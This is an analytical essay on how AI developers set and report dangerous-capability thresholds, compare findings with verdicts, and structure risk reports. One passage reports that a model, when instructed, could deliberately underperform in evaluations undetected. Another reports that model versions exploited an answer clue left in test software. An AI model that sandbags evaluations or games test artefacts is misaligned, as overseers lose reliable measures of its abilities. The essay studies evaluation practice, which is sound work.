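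The other change was to a rating from February, when Anthropic had called its models' contribution to the risk from known chemical and biological weapons "very low but not negligible". Claude Opus 4.6 had scored well on tests, but Anthropic wrote that it was hard to tell from the scores how much the model would help a real attacker over several months. The rating therefore depended heavily on the safeguards.

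Anthropic then discovered that its biological filters had not been running from May 2025 to April 2026 on the platforms where contractors rate and test its models. About 50,000 people had access, and they generated around 133 million exchanges. Outside vendors had vetted them, in many cases without screening that could have stopped even an attacker with basic training. The setting that turned off the filters had also turned off the logging that would have sent suspicious exchanges for review.

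Claude Sonnet 5 searched the exchanges for Anthropic and flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. All but 62 came from Anthropic's own teams or from red-teaming. Staff read those 62, along with 30 of the red-teaming transcripts, and found no clearly concerning misuse. An automated search can miss things, but the company considered it very unlikely that the gap had increased real-world risk.

Anthropic nevertheless changed the February rating to "low". The February report had not considered the contractor platforms, and Anthropic now thought it more likely that there were other gaps it did not know about. In terms of the Model A calculation, it had been too confident about the share of attackers its safeguards would stop. Opus 4.6's scores had not changed, so anyone who had relied on the February capability finding could keep using it.

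## Setting thresholds before the results are in

Model A's developer rated the model "High" after it got 122 of 200 questions right. Unless the developer explains in the report whether a score of 80 or 30 would have led to the same rating, readers can't tell whether the rating depended on the score at all.

### Ruling a capability in or out

A test can rule out a capability if a model with that capability would almost certainly pass, so the test should be easier than the real task. McCaslin and colleagues imagine a multiple-choice test on which undergraduates average 60%. Answering its questions is probably much easier than helping someone in a laboratory, so a score below 60% would be strong evidence that a model lacks expert-level skill.

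To rule a capability in, testers need a test that a model without it would almost certainly fail. Suppose a developer starts out 20% sure that a model has the capability, and can choose between two tests with these invented pass rates:

| Test | Pass rate with the capability | Pass rate without it | Probability after a pass | Probability after a fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy written test | 95% | 60% | 28% | 3% |
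| Hard, realistic test | 40% | 2% | 83% | 13% |

Failing the easy test nearly settles the matter, while passing it changes little. The hard test is informative mainly when the model passes.

Anthropic applies this logic in its system card for Claude Opus 4.8. In one test, the model predicts how well RNA sequences will work and tries to design better ones. Anthropic calls this test an "early indicator, necessary but insufficient" of the ability to design new biological sequences. Opus 4.8 beat the 90th percentile of 57 human participants at prediction but did not reach their 75th percentile at design. The strong prediction result could not establish the capability, and the weak design result is some evidence against it.

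Ruling out a capability also depends on the model having tried. OpenAI reports that when testers instructed GPT-6 Astra to evade its monitors, it could deliberately underperform in evaluations without being detected. This doesn't show that Astra does so unprompted, but it does mean that a developer who relies on a low score should explain why it believes the score is genuine.

### What STREAM asks for

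The sixth group of criteria in STREAM covers the conclusions that a developer draws from its tests.

| Subject | Minimum | For full marks |
|---|---|---|
| Conclusions | What the developer concluded about capability and risk, and what it did as a result | How much each test and other source of evidence contributed |
| Falsifying conditions | What results would have significantly changed the conclusion | Whether the developer registered them in advance, publicly or with a credible outsider |
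| Forecast | How performance might improve in the next 3 to 6 months, or 12 to 24 for a model with open weights | Reasons, and a tentative date for reaching the next threshold |
| Time | Some indication of how long staff had to interpret the results before release | A rough figure |
| Disagreements | Whether any notable ones arose | What they were and how the developer handled them |

The falsifying conditions matter most to someone checking a verdict. In the sample text, the developer tells the British and American testing institutes beforehand that it will move its model to a higher risk tier if at least three of these five conditions hold:

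- The model beats the average expert on two or more benchmarks.
- It raises novices' performance by at least 30 percentage points.
- Red-teamers get past the safeguards at least 40% of the time.
- Internal testers find a "major" increase in threat in four or more scenarios.
- More than half of an expert panel thinks a safe release needs stronger safeguards.

Outsiders could easily check this rule against the results, but it mixes different kinds of statement. The benchmark and uplift conditions are about the model's abilities, the red-teaming condition is about its safeguards, and the panel votes on a decision. If the developer weakened its filters, the same model could move up a tier. That is reasonable for a risk rating, but readers could not tell from the tier what the model can do.

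Reed and colleagues found no concrete falsifying conditions in any of the three 2025 reports they scored. OpenAI had preset "indicative thresholds" for internal use, and Anthropic published a threshold for each test, but neither report explained what combination of results would have changed the overall rating. Reed and colleagues suggest that developers publish in advance an indicative set of results that would signal substantially more risk than they expect. Developers could still revise their interpretation if they learned something new.

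### OpenAI's biology thresholds

OpenAI has since done part of this. The GPT-6 Astra system card gives an indicative threshold for each of the four tests for the High level in biology. Three are based on the 80th percentile of experts, and the fourth, for tacit knowledge, on the experts' most common answers.

| Test | Threshold | Astra | Astra, counting refusals as correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
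| Published protocols | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Tacit knowledge | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| Unpublished protocols | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

OpenAI counted three of the four tests as above threshold and concluded that, as a precaution, it should treat Astra as High. It added that laboratory uplift studies might change this conclusion, but did not say whether two tests would have been enough. This matters because the tacit knowledge score passes only if refusals count as correct answers. The test has 60 questions, so the two scores correspond to 38 correct answers and 16 refusals or incomplete answers. Astra would have had to get 10 of those 16 right to reach 80%.

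A score below one of these thresholds would not rule out the capability. A model that scored 30% on the virology test would miss the threshold but still beat about three quarters of the experts, and it might help a novice a great deal.

In biology, OpenAI does use low scores to conclude that it need not treat Astra as Critical. The model fell short of the threshold on all four current tests, such as predicting how mutations change a protein's function. The conclusion follows only if a model that could help an expert create a new threat would also do well on these tests. OpenAI calls the thresholds preliminary, and it set those for the three newest tests partly by surveying 14 outside experts.

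### The Critical rating for cybersecurity

OpenAI's policy gives two ways for a model to reach Critical in cybersecurity. The first is to find and exploit previously unknown flaws, or zero-days, "of all severity levels in many hardened real-world critical systems without human intervention". A hardened system has extra protection against attack. The second is to devise and carry out a new kind of attack on hardened targets, from start to finish, given only a general goal.

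OpenAI did not specify a score on any cyber test that would count as Critical. It based the verdict on benchmarks and on tests in which its experts had Astra attack a widely used browser and an operating-system kernel. Astra had the source code, standard research tools and up to 64 subagents. The experts supervised for safety and checked the results, but could not offer ideas or steer the research.

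| Words in the first condition | Evidence | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| "functional zero-day exploits" | Working exploits for unknown flaws in both targets | Little |
| "of all severity levels" | Serious flaws, including full control of the operating system from an ordinary account | Which levels OpenAI checked |
| "many hardened real-world critical systems" | One browser and one operating system, plus outside tests | How many is "many", and what counts as hardened or critical |
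| "without human intervention" | No expert guidance on the research | Whether a new instruction partway through counts |

The last row refers to the browser test. Astra's first success took 29 hours, but experts then found that the version it had attacked lacked some of the protections in the released version. They asked Astra to adapt its attack to the released version, which took another 12 hours.

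The outside evidence is less clear. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security company Irregular, describes tests on real software and hardware with no planted flaws. Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges, up from 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, but none of the seven hardest. It also found a serious flaw in a widely used database system. Irregular concluded that attackers using Astra could pose a meaningful risk to real systems, but that the abilities it observed "did not extend to successful attacks against fully hardened targets".

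OpenAI and Irregular may mean different things by "hardened", and they tested different targets. OpenAI's successes are strong evidence that Astra can attack well-protected software with very little human help. Readers could disagree about whether two such targets, together with Irregular's results, count as "many". OpenAI chose the more cautious reading, which led to stronger safeguards, but a developer could use the same vague word to keep a model below the threshold.

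OpenAI also loosened the wording in its announcement on 1 September, describing Astra as able to exploit "many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step". This resembles the first condition, but "without a person guiding each step" allows more human help than "without human intervention".

A rule set in advance would have left less to interpretation. OpenAI could have named three targets and promised to call Astra Critical if it broke into two of them within 48 hours each, without expert guidance. The browser attack took 41 hours in total and the operating-system attack less than 12, so Astra would have met the rule. With a limit of 24 hours for each target, the browser attack would not have counted. Readers could then have debated the time limit, knowing how it affected the verdict.

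### "Cannot rule out" and "has"

OpenAI announced in August, based on expert assessments and a few days of test results, that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra. It paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements and extended monitoring to all uses of the model as an agent, including in training.

That statement needed less evidence than the September finding that Astra met the threshold. A developer that has run no tests cannot rule out anything, so "cannot rule out" may reflect worrying results or a lack of good ones. In the earlier example with two tests, a pass on the easy one left the developer 28% sure that the model had the capability. The developer could not rule the capability out, but would have been wrong to report that the model had it. A pass on the hard test raised the probability to 83%, which many people would accept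 as enough for a finding, depending on how serious they thought a mistake would be.

Precautions can make sense in either case, as with the stronger safeguards Anthropic applied to Claude Opus 4. A developer that cannot rule out a capability should report what it has found, what it still has to test and which results would settle the question. In August, for example, OpenAI could have named the attacks it planned to try next and said how many failures would have led it to keep Astra at High.

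### Anthropic's change to CB-2

Anthropic's lower threshold for chemical and biological weapons, CB-1, covers models that can "significantly help" people with basic technical backgrounds, such as a science degree, obtain and use weapons with serious potential for catastrophic damage. The definition did not change between February and July 2026. Anthropic has not put a number on "significantly".

Anthropic changed CB-2, the threshold for novel weapons in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), on 26 May. The table compares the February text with the revised text, as it appears in version 3.4 from July.

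| | February | Since 26 May |
|---|---|---|
| Help from the model | "significantly help threat actors" | "functionally substitute for the scarce human expertise" that is the main barrier |
| Who gets the help | For example, "moderately resourced expert-backed teams" | A well-resourced team, such as one with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from top programmes |
| Possible harm | "far beyond" that of catastrophes such as COVID-19 | "comparable to or worse than" that of COVID-19 |
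| Comparison | None stated | What the team would otherwise need one of perhaps a few hundred world-leading specialists to do, with only the AI models of 2023 |

The new text is clearer about whom the model must replace and what the team could do without it. But Anthropic now requires more help from the model and less harm from the weapon, so neither version is stricter in every case. A model that greatly helped an expert team with a weapon far worse than COVID-19, but could not replace a leading specialist, would cross only the February threshold. A model that could replace the specialist, but only for a weapon about as harmful as COVID-19, would cross only the new threshold.

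Anthropic called the change a clarification in its system card and said that its earlier arguments that models had not crossed the old threshold would also apply to the new one. Readers comparing verdicts from before and after May need to know whether a model below the new threshold would also have been below the old one, and Anthropic's statement doesn't establish this even if it is correct.

| Model | Anthropic's verdict | Under the February text | Under the new text |
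|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview, April | Below CB-2 | Below | Below, if Anthropic's arguments carry over |
| Claude Opus 4.8, May | Below CB-2 | Probably below, since it was weaker than Mythos Preview | Below |
| Claude Mythos 5, June | Below CB-2 | Possibly above | Below |
| Claude Opus 5, July | Below CB-2 | Unclear | Below |
| Claude Mythos 5.1, September | Below CB-2 | Possibly above, if Mythos 5 was | Below |

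Mythos 5 is the model most likely to have changed category, because Anthropic thought that without safeguards it could significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors. Anthropic did not specify how destructive the resulting weapons might be. If they were no more destructive than COVID-19, Mythos 5 would have been below the February threshold too.

The category can affect how much protection people expect. Anthropic recommends that developers of models above this threshold secure them well enough that even well-funded attackers would be unlikely to steal and misuse them. It does not promise to meet that standard no matter what its competitors do, and it heavily restricted Fable 5's biology answers even without a CB-2 verdict. Still, a government that follows these verdicts might conclude that Mythos 5 was no more worrying than Mythos Preview, even though the definition had changed between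 them.

### A threshold that is hard to measure

Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research shows how much judgment can remain after several redrafts. In February, the threshold was the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher, and Anthropic complained that ruling this out took more subjective assessments than it would like. It concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 was below the threshold, but did not rely on that verdict alone. It also published a report on the risk that the model might sabotage its work, as it had promised to do for every future model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5.

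Later that month, Anthropic replaced the threshold with one for a model that could "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". Readers pointed out that this might mean doubling either the rate of progress or researchers' productivity, and in April Anthropic specified that it meant the rate of progress. Doubling the number of good ideas need not double progress if, for example, there aren't enough chips to test them.

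In July Anthropic revised the threshold again. A model now crosses it if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed and automation is plausibly a large part of the reason. If progress is normally equivalent to a ninefold increase in computing power each year, doubling its speed would mean an 81-fold increase, or two years' growth in one. Suppose instead that other sources of progress slowed to a threefold increase a year, and AI tools brought the total back to ninefold. The tools would have doubled the rate compared with a world without them, but Anthropic would not count this as crossing the threshold, because the overall rate had not risen.

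That choice is defensible because Anthropic wants to detect the start of runaway acceleration. But nobody can directly observe how fast AI would have progressed without AI tools, so staff have to estimate how much of any speed-up is due to automation. Anthropic says the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

### The case against fixed thresholds

Anthropic specified more of its tests in advance until October 2024. It dropped this approach, arguing that predefined tests can miss new risks or trigger warnings well before a model is dangerous, and that its best tests changed too often for the board to approve each one. Developers now have to make a case that a model is far enough from the threshold, using the best evidence available at the time. Before the change, Anthropic had also replaced the placeholder tasks named in its policy with what it considered a stronger test of autonomy,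 and it later listed this as one way it might have fallen short of the policy's exact wording.

Tests also become less useful over time. OpenAI retired two of its tests for High cyber capability because models had saturated them. It dropped a protein-binding test partly because some versions of Astra found a clue to the answers in the test software. The model had to pick which of five proteins would bind to a target without being told how many would, but a setting in the software contained the phrase "single_true", which revealed that only one would. A developer bound to an old threshold on such a test might restrict a model for finding a shortcut.

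These are good reasons to change thresholds, but not to leave them unstated. A developer that replaces a test or rewrites a definition can publish the date and the reason, and apply both the old and new versions to the same findings. OpenAI did something close to this when it reported Astra's results on two retired biology tests one last time. Astra scored 0% on the protein test, against a threshold of 30%. On the DNA design test, it beat a standard design program 11% of the time, against a threshold of 90%. Astra was also below the thresholds on the replacement tests, so readers can see that the switch did not change the verdict.

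Anthropic keeps a dated changelog with short explanations, which made it possible to compare the two versions of CB-2. But it did not publish a verdict on Mythos 5 under both versions. That would have required no new tests, only a sentence such as "Under the threshold in force until 26 May, we would have judged this model to be above [or below] CB-2."

Developers will still have to use some judgment, because they cannot foresee every result. A threshold they can override is still useful if they have to explain each exception. Without a threshold, a company with a product ready to sell can dismiss the scores as unimportant after seeing them.

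### A rule for Model A

The developer of Model A wants to know whether the model gives novices meaningful help with the laboratory work behind a known biological threat. It should choose a cut-off score before testing. The experts' average of 22% would be too high to rule out this capability, because a model that scored 20% would be nearly as good as the experts and might help novices considerably. If novices with web search average 10%, and the whole 95% interval for Model A's score is below that, the model would probably give them little help. On a test of 200 questions, that means 11 correct answers or fewer.

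A high score on written questions can't establish that the model helps in a laboratory, so the developer also needs a rule for an uplift trial. It decides that a gain of 5 percentage points in novices' success rate would be meaningful, and registers this table with an outside institute:

| Result | Capability finding | Verdict and decision |
|---|---|---|
| 11 or fewer of 200 correct | Ruled out | Not High; no extra safeguards |
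| 12 or more correct | Not ruled out | Treat as High; release only with filters; run a laboratory trial |
| Trial: whole 95% interval for the gain below 5 points | Ruled out for this task | Reconsider the High rating |
| Trial: interval includes 5 points | Not ruled out | Keep treating as High |
| Trial: whole interval above 5 points | Has the capability for this task | Rate as High; keep the filters |

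The developer should also register which version of the model it will test, which tools the model will have, and how many attempts it will get, since a capable model could produce 11 correct answers in a weak setup. It should also check that the trial could rule out the capability. If about 6% of novices succeed with or without the model, the trial needs roughly 175 people in each group for a result of no difference to exclude a 5-percentage-point gain.

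With 122 correct answers, Model A falls in the second row. The developer could write:

> We have neither established nor ruled out that Model A gives novices meaningful help with laboratory work, and we are treating the model as High. Under the rule we registered before testing, 11 or fewer correct answers would have ruled this out, and the model gave 122. We will reconsider the rating if a laboratory trial excludes a gain of 5 percentage points or more.

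Suppose the trial later finds a gain of 4 points, with an interval from 0 to 8. This result still doesn't rule out the capability. If the developer then decides that only a gain of 10 points would be meaningful, the same result does rule it out, and the developer may drop the High rating. The developer may have a good reason for the new threshold, but it should publish the date of the change and the verdict under each threshold, so that readers don't mistake a higher threshold for a less capable model.

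## Laying out the report so that each part can be checked

The rule for Model A is of little use to outsiders unless it appears in the report next to the score and the reasons for the cut-off. Several formats exist for this material, and it is enough to compare them by whether an outsider could keep the developer's findings, change a premise and reach a different verdict. Someone might accept Model A's 122 correct answers, doubt that a novice could follow its advice, and conclude that "High" is too cautious. If the developer never wrote down its assumptions about novices, that person can only accept or reject the report as a whole.

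### Separate headings

Anthropic's policy, as written, nearly passes this test. In version 3.4, from July 2026, Anthropic lists most of the contents of its Risk Reports under two headings. "Factual information" covers how the company chooses its threat models, the evidence about each model's abilities and behaviour, and the safeguards in place. "Risk analyses" covers the risk that remains for each threat, whether a model has crossed a threshold, the overall risk, and whether the benefits justify it.

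The headings do not fully separate facts from judgments. The factual half discusses how effective the safeguards are, which is often a matter of judgment. Anthropic also organizes its published reports by threat, so facts and judgments alternate. In the summary table of its February 2026 report, the "Current usage and capabilities" row has an entry on known chemical and biological weapons that begins "Evaluations show" and one on novel weapons that begins "We judge that". The second entry concludes that Claude Opus 4.6 could not yet give uplift to well-resourced actors. It has no test result beside it, so a reader who copied the row as a list of findings would include a judgment.

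Anthropic publishes Risk Reports every three to six months and a system card with each new model. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, explain that the Risk Reports go further than the cards because they assess overall risk and give the company's reasons for continuing. Anthropic could therefore have kept findings in the cards and verdicts in the Risk Reports, but it acknowledges in its policy that the two have "significant content in common". The September card for Mythos 5.1 repeats the August verdict that misalignment risk is "low rather than very low", just before the summary of the model's hacking results. Repeating a verdict makes it harder to correct, because every copy has to be changed.

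The policy also applies a version of the test used here, counting a Risk Report as "significantly redacted" if someone with only the public version "could not meaningfully assess whether they agree with our conclusions". That is a good standard, but Anthropic's policy requires outside review of a significantly redacted report only when the report covers a model over the threshold for automated AI research.

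In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the early warning threshold. METR could accept one verdict and question the other because it had a private version of the report and extensive unpublished data, and a reader with only the public version might not be able to do the same.

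OpenAI reports test results and safeguards in separate internal documents, the Capabilities Report and the Safeguards Report. In the Safeguards Report, staff match each way severe harm could occur with the protections against it. The Safety Advisory Group makes separate decisions about whether the model has crossed a threshold and whether the safeguards are good enough.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework lists capability thresholds and their associated risks in separate columns. For the High threshold in biology, the associated risk is more frequent attacks with known agents. A reader can agree that a model helps novices but doubt that more attacks would follow.

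The committee can therefore change a premise and see how that affects the verdict, but outsiders usually can't. OpenAI promises to publish the scope of its tests, the results, its reasons for releasing the model and, for models above High, information about safeguards. It may summarise or redact any of these, and it doesn't promise to publish its estimate of the remaining risk.

One set of findings may also need several verdicts. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, describes different protections for research, staff use and public release. A model that can break into networks poses a different risk in a sealed test environment than in a product, so the report should state which stage each verdict applies to.

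### Formats that record the reasoning

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI separates analysing risks from deciding whether they are acceptable. Under the July 2025 safety chapter, a developer identifies the risks, analyses them, and then decides whether they are acceptable using criteria it set in advance. The developer documents these steps in a Model Report for the EU's AI Office.

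The Model Report must justify the verdict, describe the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would fail, and explain how the developer decided to proceed. It must also include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. This gives officials most of what they need to replace one of the verdict's premises and reconsider the verdict. The public gets a summary at most, and only where publication is necessary to assess or reduce the risks.

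A safety case makes the connections even more explicit. It is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Its writers divide a main claim into smaller claims, attach evidence to each, and explain why the evidence supports it. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) proposes requiring developers to write structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run, but treats full safety cases as an "aspirational north star". OpenAI doubts that they can yet be as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power.

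The misalignment section of Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report already has much of this structure, with eight numbered claims. Claim 3, for example, is that severe, pervasive and unknown misalignment is very unlikely. Four smaller claims support it, about earlier models, adversarial training experiments, the current models' training, and the alignment assessment. A reader who distrusts the alignment assessment can see that Claim 3 would lose one of its four supports. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, a commentary on the report, describes the sections on automated research and on chemical and biological weapons as less formalized.

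People who write a safety case know which conclusion they have to reach, and this weakens the case. In 2006 a British Nimrod surveillance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Its safety case had missed the danger. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review (2009) found that the people who prepared it had already assumed the Nimrod was safe. An AI developer can reduce this problem by completing its record of findings before anyone builds an argument on them.

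*Audit Cards* (Staufer, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) concentrates on the circumstances of a test. It proposes that evaluators report who they are, what they tested and how, what access they had, how the developer chose and paid them, and who reviewed the work. It also asks them to state their justifications, assumptions and limitations throughout.

The researchers scored 20 evaluation reports from 2023 to 2025 on a scale of 0 to 2 for how thoroughly they covered each item. The average was 1.25 for what the evaluators tested, but 0.56 for assumptions, 0.35 for access and resources, and 0.15 for how the developer chose and paid the evaluators. No report explained what would make its results out of date. Developers have published fuller reports since then, so current scores may be higher. An audit card helps readers find the assumptions behind a test, but it doesn't separate the capability finding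 from the harm verdict.

### Leaving out the verdict

Government testers can avoid the problem by not giving a verdict on safety. When Britain set up what is now the AI Security Institute in November 2023, the government wrote that the institute's evaluations would not aim to designate any system as "safe", and doubted that existing methods could support such a verdict. The institute's 2026 assessment of Kimi K3, written with CAISI, fits this approach because its main conclusions are about how the model compares with others and which networks it could attack.

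Readers can combine findings like these with whatever premises they choose. Reporting findings without a verdict suits an institute that does not decide on releases. But a developer that releases a model has judged the risk acceptable, so leaving that judgment out of its report would only hide the premises behind it.

### Intelligence reports and medical guidelines

The 2015 version of Intelligence Community Directive 203 requires American intelligence analysts to distinguish the underlying information from their assumptions and judgments. They should state an assumption explicitly if the argument depends on it or if it bridges an important gap in the information, and explain what would follow if it were wrong. An outsider who wants to change a premise needs almost exactly this information.

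The directive also bars analysts from combining a degree of likelihood and a level of confidence in one sentence, because a judgment that an event is unlikely can rest on excellent evidence or on almost none. In February, Anthropic did something similar to what the directive forbids when it rated the risk from novel weapons as "Low risk, but with substantial uncertainty". A reader can't tell whether the company had weak evidence for a low risk or thought the risk might well be high.

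The World Health Organization and many other bodies write treatment guidelines using GRADE, a system that separates evidence from recommendations more completely. A panel first rates how certain the evidence is, from high to very low. It then makes a strong or weak recommendation, which also depends on the balance of benefits and harms, what patients value, and often cost. The evidence goes into a separate table, so a panel in a poorer country can reuse the table and recommend something else.

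The two ratings can differ widely. In 2006 a WHO panel strongly recommended the antiviral drug oseltamivir for people with H5N1 bird flu, although it rated the evidence as very low quality. The disease had killed more than half of known patients, and doctors had no better alternative. GRADE lets a panel make a strong recommendation like this without overstating the evidence. Developers make the same kind of decision when they treat a model as High on weak evidence.

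GRADE panels lower their rating for "indirectness" when a study measured something other than the outcome that matters. This is the main weakness in Model A's result, because written questions are only indirect evidence about laboratory work, however many the model gets right.

| Format | Findings apart from the verdict? | Premises written down? | Who could change a premise and redo the verdict? |
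|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Risk Reports | In the policy, less so in the reports | Many of them | Public readers in part, reviewers with private access more fully |
| OpenAI's internal reports | Yes | Threats and safeguards | The company's own committee |
| EU Model Report | Yes | Yes, with the conditions in which they fail | The AI Office |
| Safety case | No, the evidence serves the argument | Yes | Anyone with the full case |
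| Audit card | No | Those behind the test | Nobody, from the card alone |
| UK AISI's reports | Yes, with no verdict on safety | Not those needed for a verdict | Readers who supply their own premises |
| Directive 203 | Yes | The important ones | Officials with access |
| GRADE | Yes | Yes | Any other panel |

### A merged paragraph and its rewrite

Without such a format, the developer of Model A might write this:

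> Model A shows concerning, expert-level skill at laboratory troubleshooting, scoring 61% and significantly outperforming human baselines. Because it could assist malicious actors, we are treating it as High. Our robust safeguards sufficiently minimize the risk, and we conclude that Model A is safe to release.

An outsider could check only the 61% figure here, and even that is given without the number of questions. "Concerning" is a verdict, but it appears as part of the finding. "Potential" could mean a 1% chance or a 90% chance. "Sufficiently" implies a limit on acceptable risk, but the developer doesn't disclose one.

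To rewrite the paragraph, the developer has to fill those gaps. With invented figures, the result could be:

> With its trained refusals and filters removed, Model A correctly answered 122 of 200 written questions (61%) about failed experiments. Biologists with doctorates, who could search the web, averaged 22%. We have not tested whether the model's advice works in a laboratory. We put the chance that Model A gives novices meaningful help at 5%. We want precautions whenever that chance is above 1%, so we are treating the model as High. One of our two biosecurity advisers disagrees. If the help is real, releasing the model with its present filters could add up to 0.08 successful attacks a year, and our limit is 0.01. We will release the model once we have good evidence that no more than 10% of attackers can get past the filters.

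The rewrite changes the decision. The developer had to write down a limit, and its own upper estimate was eight times that limit, so "safe to release" no longer followed. The developer could have kept the original decision by setting the limit at 0.1, but it would then have had to defend accepting one extra attack every ten years.

### The records behind the summary

The summary is based on four records. The first lists the findings and gives each a label, so that other documents can cite a finding instead of restating it.

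| Label | Entry | Kind of statement |
|---|---|---|
| F1 | 122 of 200 correct (95% Wilson interval 54% to 67%); biologists averaged 22% | Test result |
| F2 | On questions of this kind, the model finds the cause of a failure more often than such biologists | Capability finding |
| F3 | No test of advice in a laboratory, or of the released version | Limit of the test |

This record should also include the details of the questions, marking, model version and human baseline, but not the word "High". The testers should complete it before the committee discusses the verdict, because a verdict can be expensive. Williams and Freund report that Anthropic's earlier policy gave the company an incentive not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, since doing so would lead to costly safeguards or even a pause.

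Next comes a table of bridging premises, the assumptions that lead from the findings to a verdict.

| Label | Premise | Owner | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| P1 | 25% chance that the skill carries over from written questions to real laboratory problems | Head of biology testing | Low: no trial yet |
| P2 | If it does, 20% chance that novices can use the advice well enough to gain 5 points or more | Biosecurity advisers | Low: the advisers disagree |
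| P3 | Missing a real danger is 100 times as bad as a needless precaution | Chief executive | None: a choice |
| P4 | If the help is real, the model without filters adds 0.004 to 0.1 successful attacks a year | Threat analysts | Low: few past cases |
| P5 | 20% to 80% of attackers get past the present filters | Safeguards team | Low: based on red-teaming |
| P6 | The release may add at most 0.01 successful attacks a year | Chief executive | None: a choice |

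The owner has to defend and update the premise. Confidence refers to the quality of the evidence, so a premise can have low probability and high confidence. P3 and P6 have no confidence level because no test could confirm them, and a reader can reject them without training in biology.

Multiplying P1 by P2 gives 5%. P3 sets the cut-off for precautions at 1/101, or about 1%. Multiplying the upper ends of P4 and P5 gives 0.08. The share in P5 would have to fall to 10% to meet the limit in P6.

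An outsider can now accept the findings, including the 122 correct answers, and rework the verdict. Someone who thinks hands-on skill is a severe barrier might lower P2 to 2%. The chance of meaningful help would then fall to 0.5%, which is below the cut-off, so the model would no longer be rated High. Someone who agrees with Brent and McKelvey that written advice is more useful than many experts believe might raise P2 to 60%, which would raise the chance to 15%. The High rating would then hold even if a missed danger were only 10 times as bad as a needless precaution.

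The third record contains the verdict and the decision:

| Field | Entry for Model A |
|---|---|
| Rule in force | Registered before testing: 12 or more correct means "treat as High" |
| Status of the capability | Neither established nor ruled out |
| Verdict on the capability | Treat as High, as a precaution (F1, P1 to P3) |
| Verdict on public release | Risk not acceptable with the present filters (P4 to P6) |
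| Decision | Release once evidence shows that P5 is 10% or less |
| Decided by | Chief executive, on the committee's advice |
| Reconsider when | The laboratory trial ends, a new jailbreak appears, or an owner changes a premise |

The status field needs a third option besides "yes" and "no". In February 2026, Anthropic described a "zone of ambiguity" in biology. Its models passed most quick tests, so it could no longer make a strong case that the risk was low, but those tests were not enough to make a strong case that the risk was high. A yes-or-no field would have forced the company to overstate its evidence.

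The last row is there because verdicts go out of date. When Anthropic discovered that its filters had not been running on its contractor platforms, it had to revise its February rating. With this layout, the safeguards team would change P5, everyone could see which verdicts depended on it, and the findings would stay the same.

### A place for dissent

The fourth record is for people who took part in the assessment and disagree with it. A note that "some reviewers raised concerns" would be useless to an outsider. The entry for Model A could be:

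> The second biosecurity adviser puts P2 at 2% because she has seen few beginners use written advice to rescue a failed experiment. Her estimate would lower the chance of meaningful help to 0.5%, and the model would not be rated High. The chief executive kept P2 at 20% because no trial has settled the question.

A reader who disagrees with the harm verdict names the premise she disputes, gives her own value for it and shows how that value changes the verdict. An outsider can then ask for the specific evidence that would resolve the disagreement.

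Anthropic's August report includes an unusual form of dissent, a review that the company asked Claude to write. According to The Next Web, the review criticized part of the report as "more reassuring than the full record supports". It also criticized Anthropic for completely redacting an incident that Claude considered among the most informative about alignment. Anthropic called the criticisms fair. The review also disclosed the dispute over raising the risk rating, but readers would learn more from a record of which premises the staff disagreed on.

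A report's summary also has to include any dissent. In October 2002 an American intelligence estimate concluded that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear weapons programme, and the State Department's intelligence bureau recorded its disagreement. The public paper issued that month left out many of the estimate's caveats and did not name the agencies that disagreed. The Senate's intelligence committee found in 2004 that removing the caveats had misrepresented the analysts' judgments to the public. This is why the rewritten summary for Model A mentions the adviser.

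### Costs

Separate records make a report longer, and many readers already have too much to read. The August Risk Report runs to 186 pages. Experts interviewed by Staufer and colleagues said policymakers have little time for evaluation reports and often read them only at a high level. The records for Model A would take about two pages, but a developer assessing a dozen capabilities would need a dozen sets.

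The work also takes time. Staufer and colleagues warn that fuller reporting could be a particular burden for small organisations and urgent evaluations. Anthropic's report of 14 August covers the situation on 15 July, and Mowshowitz commented that a month now seems like "quite a while". Developers can save some time by reusing premises. P3, P4 and P6 may need little change for Model A's successor, though someone should check P4 if the new model is much more capable. The testers would still have to produce new findings, and the owners of P1, P2 and P5 would have to review those premises again.

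Stating a finding separately also makes it easier to quote out of context. "AI beats biologists at fixing failed experiments" would be a fair headline for F2, but it would alarm readers who don't know that the developer estimated a 5% chance of meaningful help for novices. The developer can put the limit of the test beside the score, as in the rewrite, but some people will still leave it out when they quote the score. A journalist could just as easily quote "safe to release" from the merged paragraph.

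P1 and P2 are opinions, so their product, 5%, is also an opinion, even though it can look like a measurement. The developer should give ranges as well. If P1 could be anywhere from 10% to 50% and P2 from 5% to 50%, the chance of meaningful help runs from 0.5% to 25%. The 1% cut-off is near the bottom of that range, so the High rating holds under most combinations but not all.

Some premises may be too dangerous to publish. An exact figure for P5, with the evidence behind it, could help attackers choose which filters to test. Anthropic's policy is to disclose that each redaction exists and to aim to justify it briefly. The developer of Model A could do the same, leaving P5 in the table with its owner and confidence but without its value. Public readers couldn't check whether the filters are good enough, but they could still work out from P4 and P6 that the release is acceptable only if at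 most 10% of attackers get past them.

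## Who checks the findings and who checks the verdict

If the developer of Model A keeps the value of P5 out of its public report, someone outside the company should still check it. That reviewer needs the red-teaming evidence and has to judge whether it supports the developer's figure. Someone who doubts the count of 122 correct answers needs the model's answers and a way to mark them, and may have to run the model. The two checks require different skills and different access, and the developer controls all of the access.

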